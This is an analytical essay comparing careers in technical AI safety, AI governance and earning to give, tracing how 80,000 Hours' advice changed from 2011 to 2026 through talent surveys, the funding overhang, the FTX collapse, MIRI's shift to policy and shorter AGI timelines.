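# Technical alignment, AI governance or earning to give: which career best reduces AI risk?

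## Earning to give and the turn to direct work, 2011 to 2021

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, either because AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended or because people use them to do great harm. There are three main careers for someone who wants to reduce that risk. Technical AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and the central part of this work is called alignment. People in AI governance work on the laws, policies, standards and agreements that shape how companies and states build and use AI. Others earn to give, which means they take a harmless, higher-paid job and donate much of the extra income to organisations that do the research or policy work. A job spent working on the problem itself is called "direct work".

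80,000 Hours, a careers charity named after the number of hours in a typical working life, has compared routes like these since it began. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity, told the University of Oxford that it started with volunteers in 2011 and hired its first employee in 2012. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its problem profiles assess how pressing global problems are, and its career reviews assess particular jobs. It also has a podcast and a job board. It groups and labels careers rather than ranking them strictly, and it regularly adds that the best choice depends on the person.

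### Comparing a hire with a donation

The comparison starts from counterfactual impact, which is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. If a research institute would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good, the person who takes the post adds only the gap between the two candidates. A donation likewise adds little if a bigger donor would have paid anyway.

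The size of the gap depends on personal fit, meaning how well a person is likely to do in a particular job. Small differences in ability can lead to large differences in value. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives a hypothetical example in which three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. After that time is subtracted, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, so the best candidate adds five times as much as the runner-up while producing only 36% more.

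Few applicants can estimate such things from the outside, so 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* advises asking the employer. Someone who could donate $30,000 a year would ask an organisation whether it would prefer that sum or their labour. The answer applies only to that organisation, and a donor can always give to another one. The question is also hard to ask early in a career, when nobody knows how good the applicant will become.

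The same guide illustrates earning to give with Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who earns $250,000, gives away $125,000 and keeps the other $125,000. The head of a charity earns $65,000 and donates nothing. Kaufman's donation would pay the salaries of 1.9 charity heads, somewhat short of the "several" that 80,000 Hours mentions, and he keeps nearly twice the charity head's income.

The comparison depends heavily on the $65,000 figure, which comes from a 2012 report on non-profit pay. In that report, almost half of the large organisations paid their chief executives more than $150,000, so Kaufman's $125,000 gift would not cover even one such salary. More importantly, the comparison ignores whether the charity can find a good person to hire. 80,000 Hours concedes that there may have been no good chief executives in Kaufman's chosen areas who needed the funding. If the charity can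 hire people as able as Kaufman, his money buys nearly twice what his labour would. That advantage disappears if the people it finds are half as good as he would be, and if it finds nobody, the money goes unspent. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics, and he now expects most of his impact to come from that work.

### The early case for earning to give

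When it launched in 2011, 80,000 Hours called earning to give "professional philanthropy" and explained it by comparing a banker with a charity worker. 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* (2011) recounts how MacAskill argued on BBC radio that a person who enters a lucrative career in order to give away much of the income can fund several aid workers, and so do several times as much good. The interviewer, John Humphrys, objected that by this logic everyone should become a banker and nobody should work for a charity. MacAskill's argument, however, was about what one more person should do, given what everyone else is doing. Still, Humphrys had touched on a point that would matter later, that each additional banker does less good as their number grows.

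MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, gave the academic version of the argument for earning to give, with four reasons. Lucrative careers pay far more than charities do. Donors can give their money to whichever cause does the most good. They can also change causes more easily than specialists can, which helps because nobody is certain which cause is best. Finally, a charity will usually fill its vacancy with someone else, whereas whoever would otherwise have taken the donor's banking job would probably not have given the money away. MacAskill also considered the objections that a lucrative career may do harm or compromise a person's integrity.

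Earning to give was never the only suggestion, though people remembered the banker. *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* paraphrases an early exchange in which a socialist critic complained that high earners tie their interests to those of capital and give up on political change. Benjamin Todd, the charity's other founder, and his colleague Farquhar replied that research and advocacy were options too.

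In July 2015 MacAskill tried to correct that impression in an 80,000 Hours post, *Only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term*. He asked colleagues what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if "open to pursuing any career path", should "on the margin" aim to earn to give long term. Rob Wiblin said 10%, MacAskill and Roman Duda 15%, and Todd 20%, for a median of 15%.

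MacAskill called this a straw poll, and it covered only four people, who worked together. The question excluded anyone with a strong preference for a well-paid career, and anyone who wanted to spend a few years in consulting to build career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more useful) while donating. The words "on the margin" also made it a question about the next few graduates, not about the right make-up of the whole movement.

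MacAskill's reasons have held up better than the number. Effective altruist organisations were reporting that they lacked people more than money. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, planned to spend most of a multi-billion-dollar fortune over 30 to 40 years, and it needed people who could spend it well. Research on the responsible development of AI, "an extremely niche area" a couple of years before, was now receiving millions from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (the grantmaker that works with Good Ventures, since renamed Coefficient Giving). However, MacAskill cautioned that the AI field was so small that it might start new activities able to absorb much more money, in which case the shortage of people would be temporary.

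He also admitted that 80,000 Hours had led with earning to give as "a marketing strategy", and that this may have been a mistake. A blog at Oxford's Uehiro Centre contrasted this with his advice two years earlier to avoid charity work and aim for Wall Street.

Peter Hurford, an effective altruist who had been trying to raise money for several projects, thought 15% far too low. He suggested 50% for the movement, and perhaps as much as 80%. If an organisation spends $50,000 a year on each employee, and 15 donors have to support 85 employees, each donor must give about $283,000 a year (Hurford's own figure was higher, at over $330,000). Yet people who were earning to give had donated about $16,500 on average in 2014. Even if the average rose to $50,000, the movement would need one donor for every employee, hence Hurford's 50%. He added that worthwhile projects were still going without funding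 while everyone assumed that someone else had paid.

Hurford was right that small donors could not cover such a cost. But his calculation assumes that donors inside the movement pay the salary of everyone who is not a donor. Governments and universities pay many of the people who work on policy and research, and a foundation with billions can give as much as a great many software engineers. He was also answering a somewhat different question, about everyone in the movement rather than flexible graduates from good universities.

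By contrast, 80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* in November 2015, and "talent gap" became the movement's term for its main problem.

### The priority paths of 2018

80,000 Hours' *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (August 2018) reflected the change of emphasis in its list of ten "priority paths". AI policy and strategy came first, technical AI safety research second, and grantmaking, which means finding and assessing projects for a philanthropic fund, third. Earning to give was ninth, and the list included it only through quantitative trading, where a successful person can make millions.

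80,000 Hours put AI policy one place above AI research in its numbered list of paths, but it did not call the order a ranking, so that difference probably means little. The gap between those two paths and earning to give means more, because the same article sorted careers into five broad categories and put "Otherwise, earn to give" last. Donating had become the option for people who could not find a good path through research, policy, non-profit work or an unusual talent. The article also warned that the priority paths were extremely competitive, which meant that many readers would end up in that last category.

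### What employers said a hire was worth

The main numerical support for this advice came from surveys of leaders in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported on a survey of 38 people in August 2017, most of whom responded at a forum in Oakland. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) covered the 2018 round, which had 37 respondents. The respondents were mostly senior staff at organisations founded by committed effective altruists, including Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group. Three respondents each year worked at 80,000 Hours itself.

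The question that drew attention was roughly this: if a typical recent hire could not work for you or anyone else for three years, how much money today would make up for the loss?

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
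| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |

Taken at face value, the 2018 median means that a junior employee would have to donate $150,000 a year to help the organisation as much from outside, which few people can afford. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same leaders rated a lack of talent at 2.8 and a lack of funding at 1.5 for how much each held their organisations back.

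In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add a person to the community who could get a given job. The median answer was $2.5 million for someone able to do technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and $1.43 million for an AI strategy researcher. It was apparently also $2.5 million for someone able to get an AI-related post as a senior security official in the US government (the row of results has no label, but its position matches the question). The typical respondent therefore valued the technical researcher and the official about equally. The averages differ much more, at $3.3 million for the researcher and $11.8 million for the official, because a few respondents thought the official was worth far more. Only 18 people answered, and they may have made quite different assumptions about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with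 the money.

Critics soon asked why, if a junior hire was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, these organisations were hiring so slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, that the survey had asked about people whom the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust. The next hire still has to be found, trained and trusted, takes up senior staff's time and may not work out, so an organisation can value its last recruit highly and still have good reason not to look for another.

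This explained the slow hiring but somewhat weakened the original advice. One commenter argued beneath the post that every burden hiring places on an organisation is also a reason to prefer earning to give, since a donor takes up no manager's time. 80,000 Hours replied that donations often pay for new hires, who create the same burdens. The commenter answered that this holds only if the money goes to new hires, and that a charity might spend it on higher salaries, advertising or grants to others. Another commenter worried that a 23-year-old consultant might hear that the movement is desperate for good people, abandon a promising career and end up applying for jobs indefinitely.

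80,000 Hours went further in 2019 and recommended against relying on the figures at all. Most respondents had thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes. They might have overrated their own staff, or forgotten that the money could go to another charity. Some could raise funds so easily that an extra donation meant little to them, so a high figure would reflect the low value of money to that organisation more than the high value of the employee. Any one application had a less than 10% chance of success, and the surveyed organisations had perhaps 20 to 40 openings a year between them.

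Rethink Priorities' later *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* suggests how much the wording had mattered, because it separated two questions that the early rounds had not distinguished. Compared with leaving the post empty, leaders valued a junior hire at $272,222 on average and a senior one at $1.45 million. Compared with their second-choice candidate, they valued the first choice at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. An applicant who wants to know their counterfactual impact needs these smaller figures, which are about a third of the larger ones. For most people with ordinary salaries, being the clear first choice for such a job would still do more good than donating to the same employer, but an applicant who only just makes the shortlist cannot assume this.

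80,000 Hours had meanwhile begun to drop the phrase "talent gap", which it had popularised. Its November 2018 article *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* argued that fields lack specific skills, not "talent" in general. An AI safety group, for example, might have more than enough keen graduates but too few people who can lead a research team.

### The funding overhang of 2021

In July 2021, Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from around $10 billion in 2015, growth of about 37% a year. About $22.5 billion of this came from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, a number that had grown by 10 to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020. Todd described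 his figures as extremely rough and said the funding total could easily be off by $10 billion.

Donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of what they had committed. Todd called the surplus a funding overhang: money that a cause cannot yet spend well for lack of people and projects. He illustrated it with round numbers. Assume that a fortune can yield 2% a year for ever, that the movement's donors employ 30% of its members, and that each employee costs $100,000. The overhang is then

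*yearly overhang = 2% × total funds − 30% × members × $100,000*

In 2015, $10 billion yields $200 million a year and salaries for 2,500 people cost $75 million, leaving $125 million. In 2021, $50 billion yields $1 billion and salaries for 7,500 people cost $225 million, leaving $775 million. The number of people tripled and the surplus grew sixfold. Even if money and people had grown at the same rate, the surplus would have grown with them.

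In that situation an extra donor mostly adds to money that is already waiting to be spent, while an extra person who can put it to use may allow millions of dollars more to be spent. Todd named three kinds of such people: researchers who come up with large projects, founders and managers who can run them, and grantmakers who can judge them. He would typically give up a donor of at least $3 million a year, and often one of more than $10 million, for one more such person with a good fit. For junior and supporting staff, his range was $400,000 to $4 million a year. Like the survey answers, these figures are personal judgements, but Todd at least gave a mechanism for his.

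The overhang was largest in work on the long-term future, which includes AI. Todd noted that biosecurity already had an established profession when the donors arrived, so funding produced progress fairly quickly. AI safety had no such community, and spending there took longer. The people he most wanted to find included someone who could lead an AI research lab and someone who could found another CSET, a Washington think tank on technology and security. Because taxpayers fund government posts, their value hardly depended on how much money effective altruists had.

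Junior jobs were still hard to get. Todd estimated from job advertisements that about 240 supporting roles opened each year, while perhaps 1,000 members at the start of their careers wanted one. He also thought smaller donors could still be useful. They could fund individuals and odd projects that Open Philanthropy would not consider, invest the money until the overhang shrank, or give to causes that still lacked money, such as global health. But he encouraged people early in their careers to consider other options first, and those already earning to give to think seriously about switching.

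Todd acknowledged that his estimate was vulnerable because FTX "could easily fall 80% in a market crash". The exchange collapsed in November 2022. Removing its money from his illustration reduces the yearly surplus from $775 million to about $445 million, so on his assumptions there would still have been more money than people to spend it.

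## Less funding and more openings in policy, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours published a profile of AI risk. Its main author, Benjamin Hilton, estimated a chance of around 10% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. He estimated that only about 300 people worldwide were working directly to reduce that risk, and that spending on this work came to about $50 million in 2020.

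Both figures are rough. Hilton went through a database of AI organisations, judged what share of each one's staff worked on existential risk, and was 90% confident that the total was between about 100 and 1,500. He also estimated that the world spent between $1 billion and $340 billion a year on making AI more capable. 80,000 Hours says that even the lowest figure would be around 100 times the spending on safety. In fact, $1 billion is 20 times $50 million, but the field was very small by any of these estimates.

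One more person tends to add more in a small field than in a crowded one, because much of the most valuable work is still undone. 80,000 Hours therefore recommended both technical research and policy work, and listed earning to give among the supporting roles, alongside operations and journalism. But a commenter on the announcement pointed out that the field had very few senior people to train newcomers, which limits how many it can take in at once.

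### What disappeared with FTX

FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million across all its causes by September.

The part that concerned AI was smaller than the headlines suggested. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* (2022) cited a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million went to Anthropic, leaving roughly $30 million for all the others. That was still more than half of Hilton's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2020. People at these organisations also feared that the bankruptcy proceedings would force them to return money they had received.

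The bigger loss was money that people had been counting on, which *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) put at several hundred million dollars a year, again across all causes. By mid-2023 there were signs that AI safety had become funding-constrained, meaning it would gain more from extra money than from extra suitable people. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, expected to fall short by $450,000 a month. Another funder, Lightspeed Grants, received about 600 applications for a round of about $5 million. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good projects, and that this had reversed within a month or two.

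Much of this evidence was word of mouth, and a large number of applications does not prove that the rejected ones were good. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, still had money but lacked people to assess grants. In September 2023, only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical AI safety. A good project could therefore go unfunded even though part of the 2021 funding overhang nominally remained. Either another donor or another grantmaker would have helped such a project.

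### Two lessons from the collapse

80,000 Hours had encouraged FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to earn to give, and had featured him on its website as a model. The charity said in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it no longer endorsed this, and it began removing its praise of him. By the end of November it had also removed its links to the Future Fund, which it had recommended as a place to work or apply for money. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* calls featuring him "a mistake we deeply regret" and says the charity has changed how it vets such stories.

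80,000 Hours (2023) listed ten changes to its advice in May 2023, only one of which was about funding. The charity moved founding a new organisation from its priority paths to a list of especially competitive options, partly because there was less funding and partly because so many new projects had already started. Nearly all the other changes were about conduct. The charity expanded its advice on avoiding accidental harm, toned down its language about maximising impact, and told readers to limit possible damage before pursuing large gains.

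80,000 Hours came to use Bankman-Fried as a cautionary example in its guide to earning to give. The guide advises against taking a job you think is harmful, even if your donations seem to outweigh the harm. 80,000 Hours is also unsure how strongly to recommend trying to become extremely rich, since someone with a fortune to protect will be tempted to act unethically. It recommends that anyone who tries have advisers willing to object, formal checks on how they run their company, and a plan made in advance for sharing decisions about the money with others.

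The collapse of FTX left money scarcer, which made each donation worth more and strengthened the case for earning to give. The moral warnings weakened that case, but mainly for people who hope to make a fortune. 80,000 Hours thinks the danger is slight for an accountant, engineer or doctor who gives away part of a salary, and it notes that politicians and the heads of large organisations face the same temptations as the very rich. FTX is therefore a poor reason to prefer a career in government to a well-paid ordinary job.

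It did make earning to give somewhat less appealing, though. 80,000 Hours believes that one very wealthy and committed donor could do more good than everyone else who earns to give combined. People who choose not to aim for that much wealth will probably donate far less.

### Why small donors mattered again

In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had described the funding overhang three years earlier, was encouraging people to donate. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Todd argued that the field had grown quickly since the release of ChatGPT and that funding had not kept up.

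More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, among which Todd listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can have feelings, outreach to high-school students, and the "rationality community", a network around the website LessWrong in which he included MIRI. There were other gaps because more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and because foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Todd also suspected that Open Philanthropy was giving too little to technical non-profits, because it had struggled to hire people who could assess them.

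He guessed that organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others in the recent round. If that is right, $50,000 given to a project just below the higher bar does as much good as $75,000 to $150,000 given to one that barely meets Good Ventures' bar. The fund had planned to distribute between $5 million and $15 million, but it found enough good applicants to spend over $19 million and still left funding gaps. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and has a budget in the millions, received $250,000.

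Small donors also had an advantage over a large foundation like Open Philanthropy, which could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, or individuals who needed money fast. Todd suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors", who find such projects early and pass the successful ones on to Open Philanthropy to expand. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented on a copy of Todd's post that it had convinced him to sell an extra $200,000 of his OpenAI shares so that he could donate quickly.

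Todd's multipliers are guesses by someone who had just worked on one grant round. 80,000 Hours republished his post in January 2025, but marked it as his personal view. Even if his numbers are right, they do not make earning to give better than direct work for someone who is good at both. In 2021 he had valued such a person at millions of dollars a year, while a $50,000 donation tripled in value would be worth only $150,000.

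His advice was also better suited to people who already had money than to people choosing a career. He expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which is a good reason to give immediately. A student who would need five years to reach a high salary could not count on those gaps still being there. Much more money did arrive in 2025 and 2026.

### ChatGPT and the two career reviews of 2023

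OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX failed. Over the next year, governments came to treat AI risk as an ordinary subject. Britain set up a taskforce on the most capable models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

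In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published new reviews of careers in technical safety research and AI governance, with different accounts of how one person could reduce the risk. For technical research to help, it wrote, a safety method must leave a system nearly as useful as its less safe competitors, or companies will not adopt it, and must keep working as systems become more capable. Governance could help by preventing the release of dangerous systems, discouraging races between companies or countries, and slowing development if safety falls behind.

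The entry routes also differed. A strong software engineer could apply at once for experimental safety work, even without machine learning experience. Someone who could get into one of the ten best doctoral programmes in machine learning was on course to lead research, though a doctorate takes four to six years. 80,000 Hours thought AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, but still advised readers to worry more about whether a doctorate suited them than about the delay. Mathematicians could try theoretical work, though it had fewer jobs.

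There was no standard route into AI governance. 80,000 Hours divided the field into work in government, policy research, industry, advocacy, auditing and international coordination, and acknowledged that some of these had few openings yet. It suggested starting with an internship, a job in a congressional office or think tank, or a degree in law or policy. Many of the most important American posts are open only to US citizens. But employers in Washington often highly value technical qualifications that the people who hold them consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science.

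80,000 Hours said that technical research jobs were very hard to get, that preparing for one could take years, and that researchers strongly disagreed about which approaches would work. Many of the best places to learn were the companies building the most advanced AI, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab* warned that some jobs there could do substantial harm. Government work tends to be slower and worse paid than technical research, and some people the charity had advised went into policy, burned out and left. 80,000 Hours used the 2020 median for software engineers around San Francisco, $222,000, as a guide to technical researchers' pay. At that level, some researchers could donate about as much as people who earn to give.

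80,000 Hours gave almost the same verdict on technical research and governance, and ranked neither above the other. It said technical research "may just be the highest-impact thing" for someone it suits, and that governance could be the highest-impact option for many people. But it immediately followed its recommendation of governance with a warning to take great care not to make the dangers worse.

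### Was policy the more neglected career?

Hilton's figures give some support to the view that policy work was more neglected than technical research. He thought about two-thirds of the 300 people worked on technical research, which leaves around 100 for strategy, policy and advocacy. One more person would enlarge the technical group by 0.5% and the policy group by 1%. If both kinds of work matter equally and both yield less as more people join, the newcomer to policy adds about twice as much. The 2023 review counted 300 technical researchers alone, which would make the imbalance larger.

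Timing strengthened the argument, because governments were taking up the subject before many people had relevant expertise, and laws passed early may shape later ones. But the two-to-one ratio comes from an estimate that could be several times too high or too low. The estimate also leaves out the many officials and academics who worked on AI policy without focusing on extinction, some of whom probably did useful work.

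A more serious difficulty is that extra people help only if they know what to push for. 80,000 Hours wrote of AI governance in 2023 that "there's no roadmap here", and that few concrete proposals were ready for a government to adopt. Several experts told it that much research on AI governance might prove useless. Campaigners could also do harm by winning a weak law that crowds out a better one, raising tension between the United States and China, setting a precedent that dangerous people later exploit, or persuading the public that the risks are under control when they are not.

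These arguments are stronger against campaigning in haste than against a career in policy. If nobody knows which rules would work, the field needs people to find out, as 80,000 Hours itself concluded. It advised beginners to build skills and contacts, rather than aim at one particular job, so that they would be ready when a good opportunity came. Somebody can spend five years learning how a legislature works before choosing a policy to support.

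### MIRI turns from alignment to policy

MIRI changed its priorities much more than 80,000 Hours did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that their latest research programme had "largely failed". In 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably now come before research (MIRI, 2024).

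The institute gave two reasons. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, because most of its researchers expected AGI (AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people) within ten years and it thought most work in the field avoided the central difficulties. Second, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was *Time* magazine's most viewed page for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

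MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to build the legal and technical means to stop it later. Duleba (2024) put the objective more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Bourgon thought every other plan he knew of was less likely to work, though he did not claim that this one was likely to.

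That comparison depends on how hard alignment is. If research will almost certainly come too late, even a small chance of a treaty is worth more than another researcher. But 80,000 Hours judged the technical problem "moderately tractable", and Hilton's 10% risk estimate implies that AI will most likely not cause an existential catastrophe even without a global halt. People who hold these views can reasonably expect research to reduce the danger further, and will be more reluctant to give up the benefits of advanced AI for an unknown number of years.

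The failure of MIRI's programme is only weak evidence about the prospects of other methods, such as experiments on existing models. MIRI would answer that such experiments miss the hardest part of the problem, which appears only when systems are smarter than the people checking them. Researchers could not settle this in 2024 because no such system existed to test.

In a footnote to the announcement, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the change. They thought research was still what MIRI did best, and expected more from convincing government scientists and AI companies with technical evidence than from hoping for strong regulation within one to three years. A commenter feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and only discourage people from doing technical research.

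MIRI continued some research, and part of its new work needed technical skills. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a team for "technical AI governance", which would look for weaknesses in companies' safety policies, design alternative standards and advise policymakers. The team started with two people, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year.

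## Which direct work to do as timelines shortened, 2025 to 2026

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept investigating careers in many other areas. It now thought that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much earlier than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for the technology, so there was still a chance to shape those rules. The charity also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well along with everything else.

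It said it would do almost no further research on careers unrelated to AI and would do less to build the effective altruism community. Its old articles would stay online, though perhaps less prominently, and its job board would set a higher bar for other kinds of vacancy. It called the change a bet that might not pay off. It still did not think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

One reader commented under the announcement that the new work was valuable but belonged in a sister organisation with its own name. They argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted source of advice on many causes, and that smaller projects could not soon replace it. They added that if AI will transform the world in five years, as the charity assumed, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

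A staff member answered that a separate website was still possible, but that the charity had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and that the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. They agreed about nuclear weapons and pandemics, which the new strategy still covered where they affect how the arrival of AGI goes. They also conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of the charity's usual audience, and so might even reduce its effect on AI. How serious that loss would be depends on how many people come for general advice and later move into AI, and neither side gave a figure.

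### Training first or starting now

The earlier AGI arrives, the less time a person has to use whatever career capital they build. Suppose that training takes two years and that useful work ends when AGI arrives. If AGI comes in three years, someone who trains first has one useful year, and someone who starts now has three. If it comes in ten years, they have eight and ten. Training first is therefore better only if it multiplies a person's yearly usefulness by more than

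*years until AGI ÷ (years until AGI − years of training)*

This comes to 3 if AGI is three years away, but only 1.25 if it is ten years away.

Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to come in three years or ten can expect 4.5 useful years after training, against 6.5 without it, so training has to make them about 1.4 times as useful to make up for the lost time. That is close to the gain required if AGI were certain to take ten years, because the longer timeline contains most of the working years. The required gain rises if work counts for more when time is short. If a year's work is worth three times as much when AGI comes in three years, training has to make them about 1.7 times as useful.

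This calculation simplifies real careers, since people also learn on the job and some work may still matter after AGI, but it shows why long courses of study lost some of their appeal. A student who began a doctorate in 2025 and took four to six years would finish between 2029 and 2031, around when the charity now thought AGI plausible.

In a May 2026 interview with his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd set out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. Forecasters he respected had told him there was about a 10% chance that AI would start to automate AI research that year, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd still thought that not everyone should plan for the earliest date, because a new graduate and a senior government official have such different leverage.

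The official already has authority and contacts, so two more years of preparation would add little and would waste the official's best chance to act if AGI came early. The graduate might become several times as useful in that time, and would give up only two years of a beginner's work. It therefore makes sense for the official to act on the short timeline and for the graduate to bet on a longer one. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd argued that people still have time to build up their position under all but the most extreme forecasts.

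In May he nevertheless recommended preparation that would take only months. He suggested eleven essential readings and a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, and then asking people at suitable organisations how to become the best candidate within three months. He thought people with no background in AI could move into operations, communications or policy in a couple of months. This is most plausible for someone who has already managed an office or a press team for years and lacks only knowledge of AI. A graduate can learn the same things just as quickly, but will then compete with many others who have done so.

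### The "key bottleneck" label

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* listed 24 careers, and six of them carried the label "key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field, training them and matching them to work
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations, or helping good ones to grow
- technical governance, which brings technical expertise into policy

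Technical safety research, earning to give, AI policy research, AI policy jobs in the US government, and AI security had no label.

The label most naturally means that a shortage of people in these careers is holding back other work. It does not mean that a given person would do more good in them than in the other 18, since 80,000 Hours presented all 24 as the highest-impact careers it knew of and told readers to choose among them by personal fit. A bottleneck career can also be very hard to enter, because employers may be short of people with rare skills and have no use for anyone else. Most of the unlabelled careers are listed alphabetically, so their order is not a ranking.

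Technical governance and electoral politics had a label, but congressional staffing and most other policy careers did not, so the labels do not place governance as a whole above technical research either.

By September the careers menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* had no bottleneck labels. It listed technical research, governance, fieldbuilding and grantmaking under "AI-focused" paths, and earning to give under "other top paths". The second group also included electoral politics and pandemic prevention, so the paths were grouped by subject, and the grouping does not mean that the charity had come to value earning to give less.

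### Thousands of trainees and too few mentors

Technical research probably lacked the label because so many people were already training for it. Most newcomers enter through short training programmes called fellowships. A fieldbuilder who gathered the published evidence on hiring in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to graduate that year, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. 80,000 Hours counted just over a thousand people working full time on AI risk in 2025. One year's graduates would outnumber that workforce by about two to one, although some people may attend more than one fellowship.

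These graduates need supervisors. John Teichman of MATS, a leading research training programme, interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the shortage of experienced researchers forces organisations to be extremely selective. A team with no spare mentors can hire only people who already work well alone. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* likewise attributes the difficulty of finding a job to a shortage of managers.

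MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Apollo Research came out of the programme. But MATS is prestigious and picks strong candidates, some of whom would have found such work without it. Nobody has comparable figures for most of the smaller programmes, and much of the published evidence on hiring comes from MATS.

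Todd gave METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, as another example of how the shortage limits work. METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, so finishing them would take roughly four to seven years. Todd mentioned this as a reason to donate, but a donation would help only if METR could find people to hire.

Alignment researchers in effect advise entrants to show that they can already do the work. As a rough test for research engineers, Google DeepMind's safety team asked whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, looked for people with ideas about open problems, experience proving theorems or designing algorithms, and broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, who had already thought a lot about alignment.

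The programming test has probably lost some of its value. Todd noted in May that AI was already very good at software tasks that take several hours, and Teichman's findings suggest that organisations will want fewer junior researchers as AI improves. A person who can choose promising experiments or direct other people's is harder to replace. Research managers are especially scarce, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers. Yet 80,000 Hours listed research management without a bottleneck label, which is another reason not to rely too much on its labels.

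### The case for fieldbuilding

Far fewer people train for non-research work than for research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 300 people would complete non-research fellowships in 2026, compared with 2,000 for research fellowships. The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it was looking for someone to help run the fellowship at the same time.

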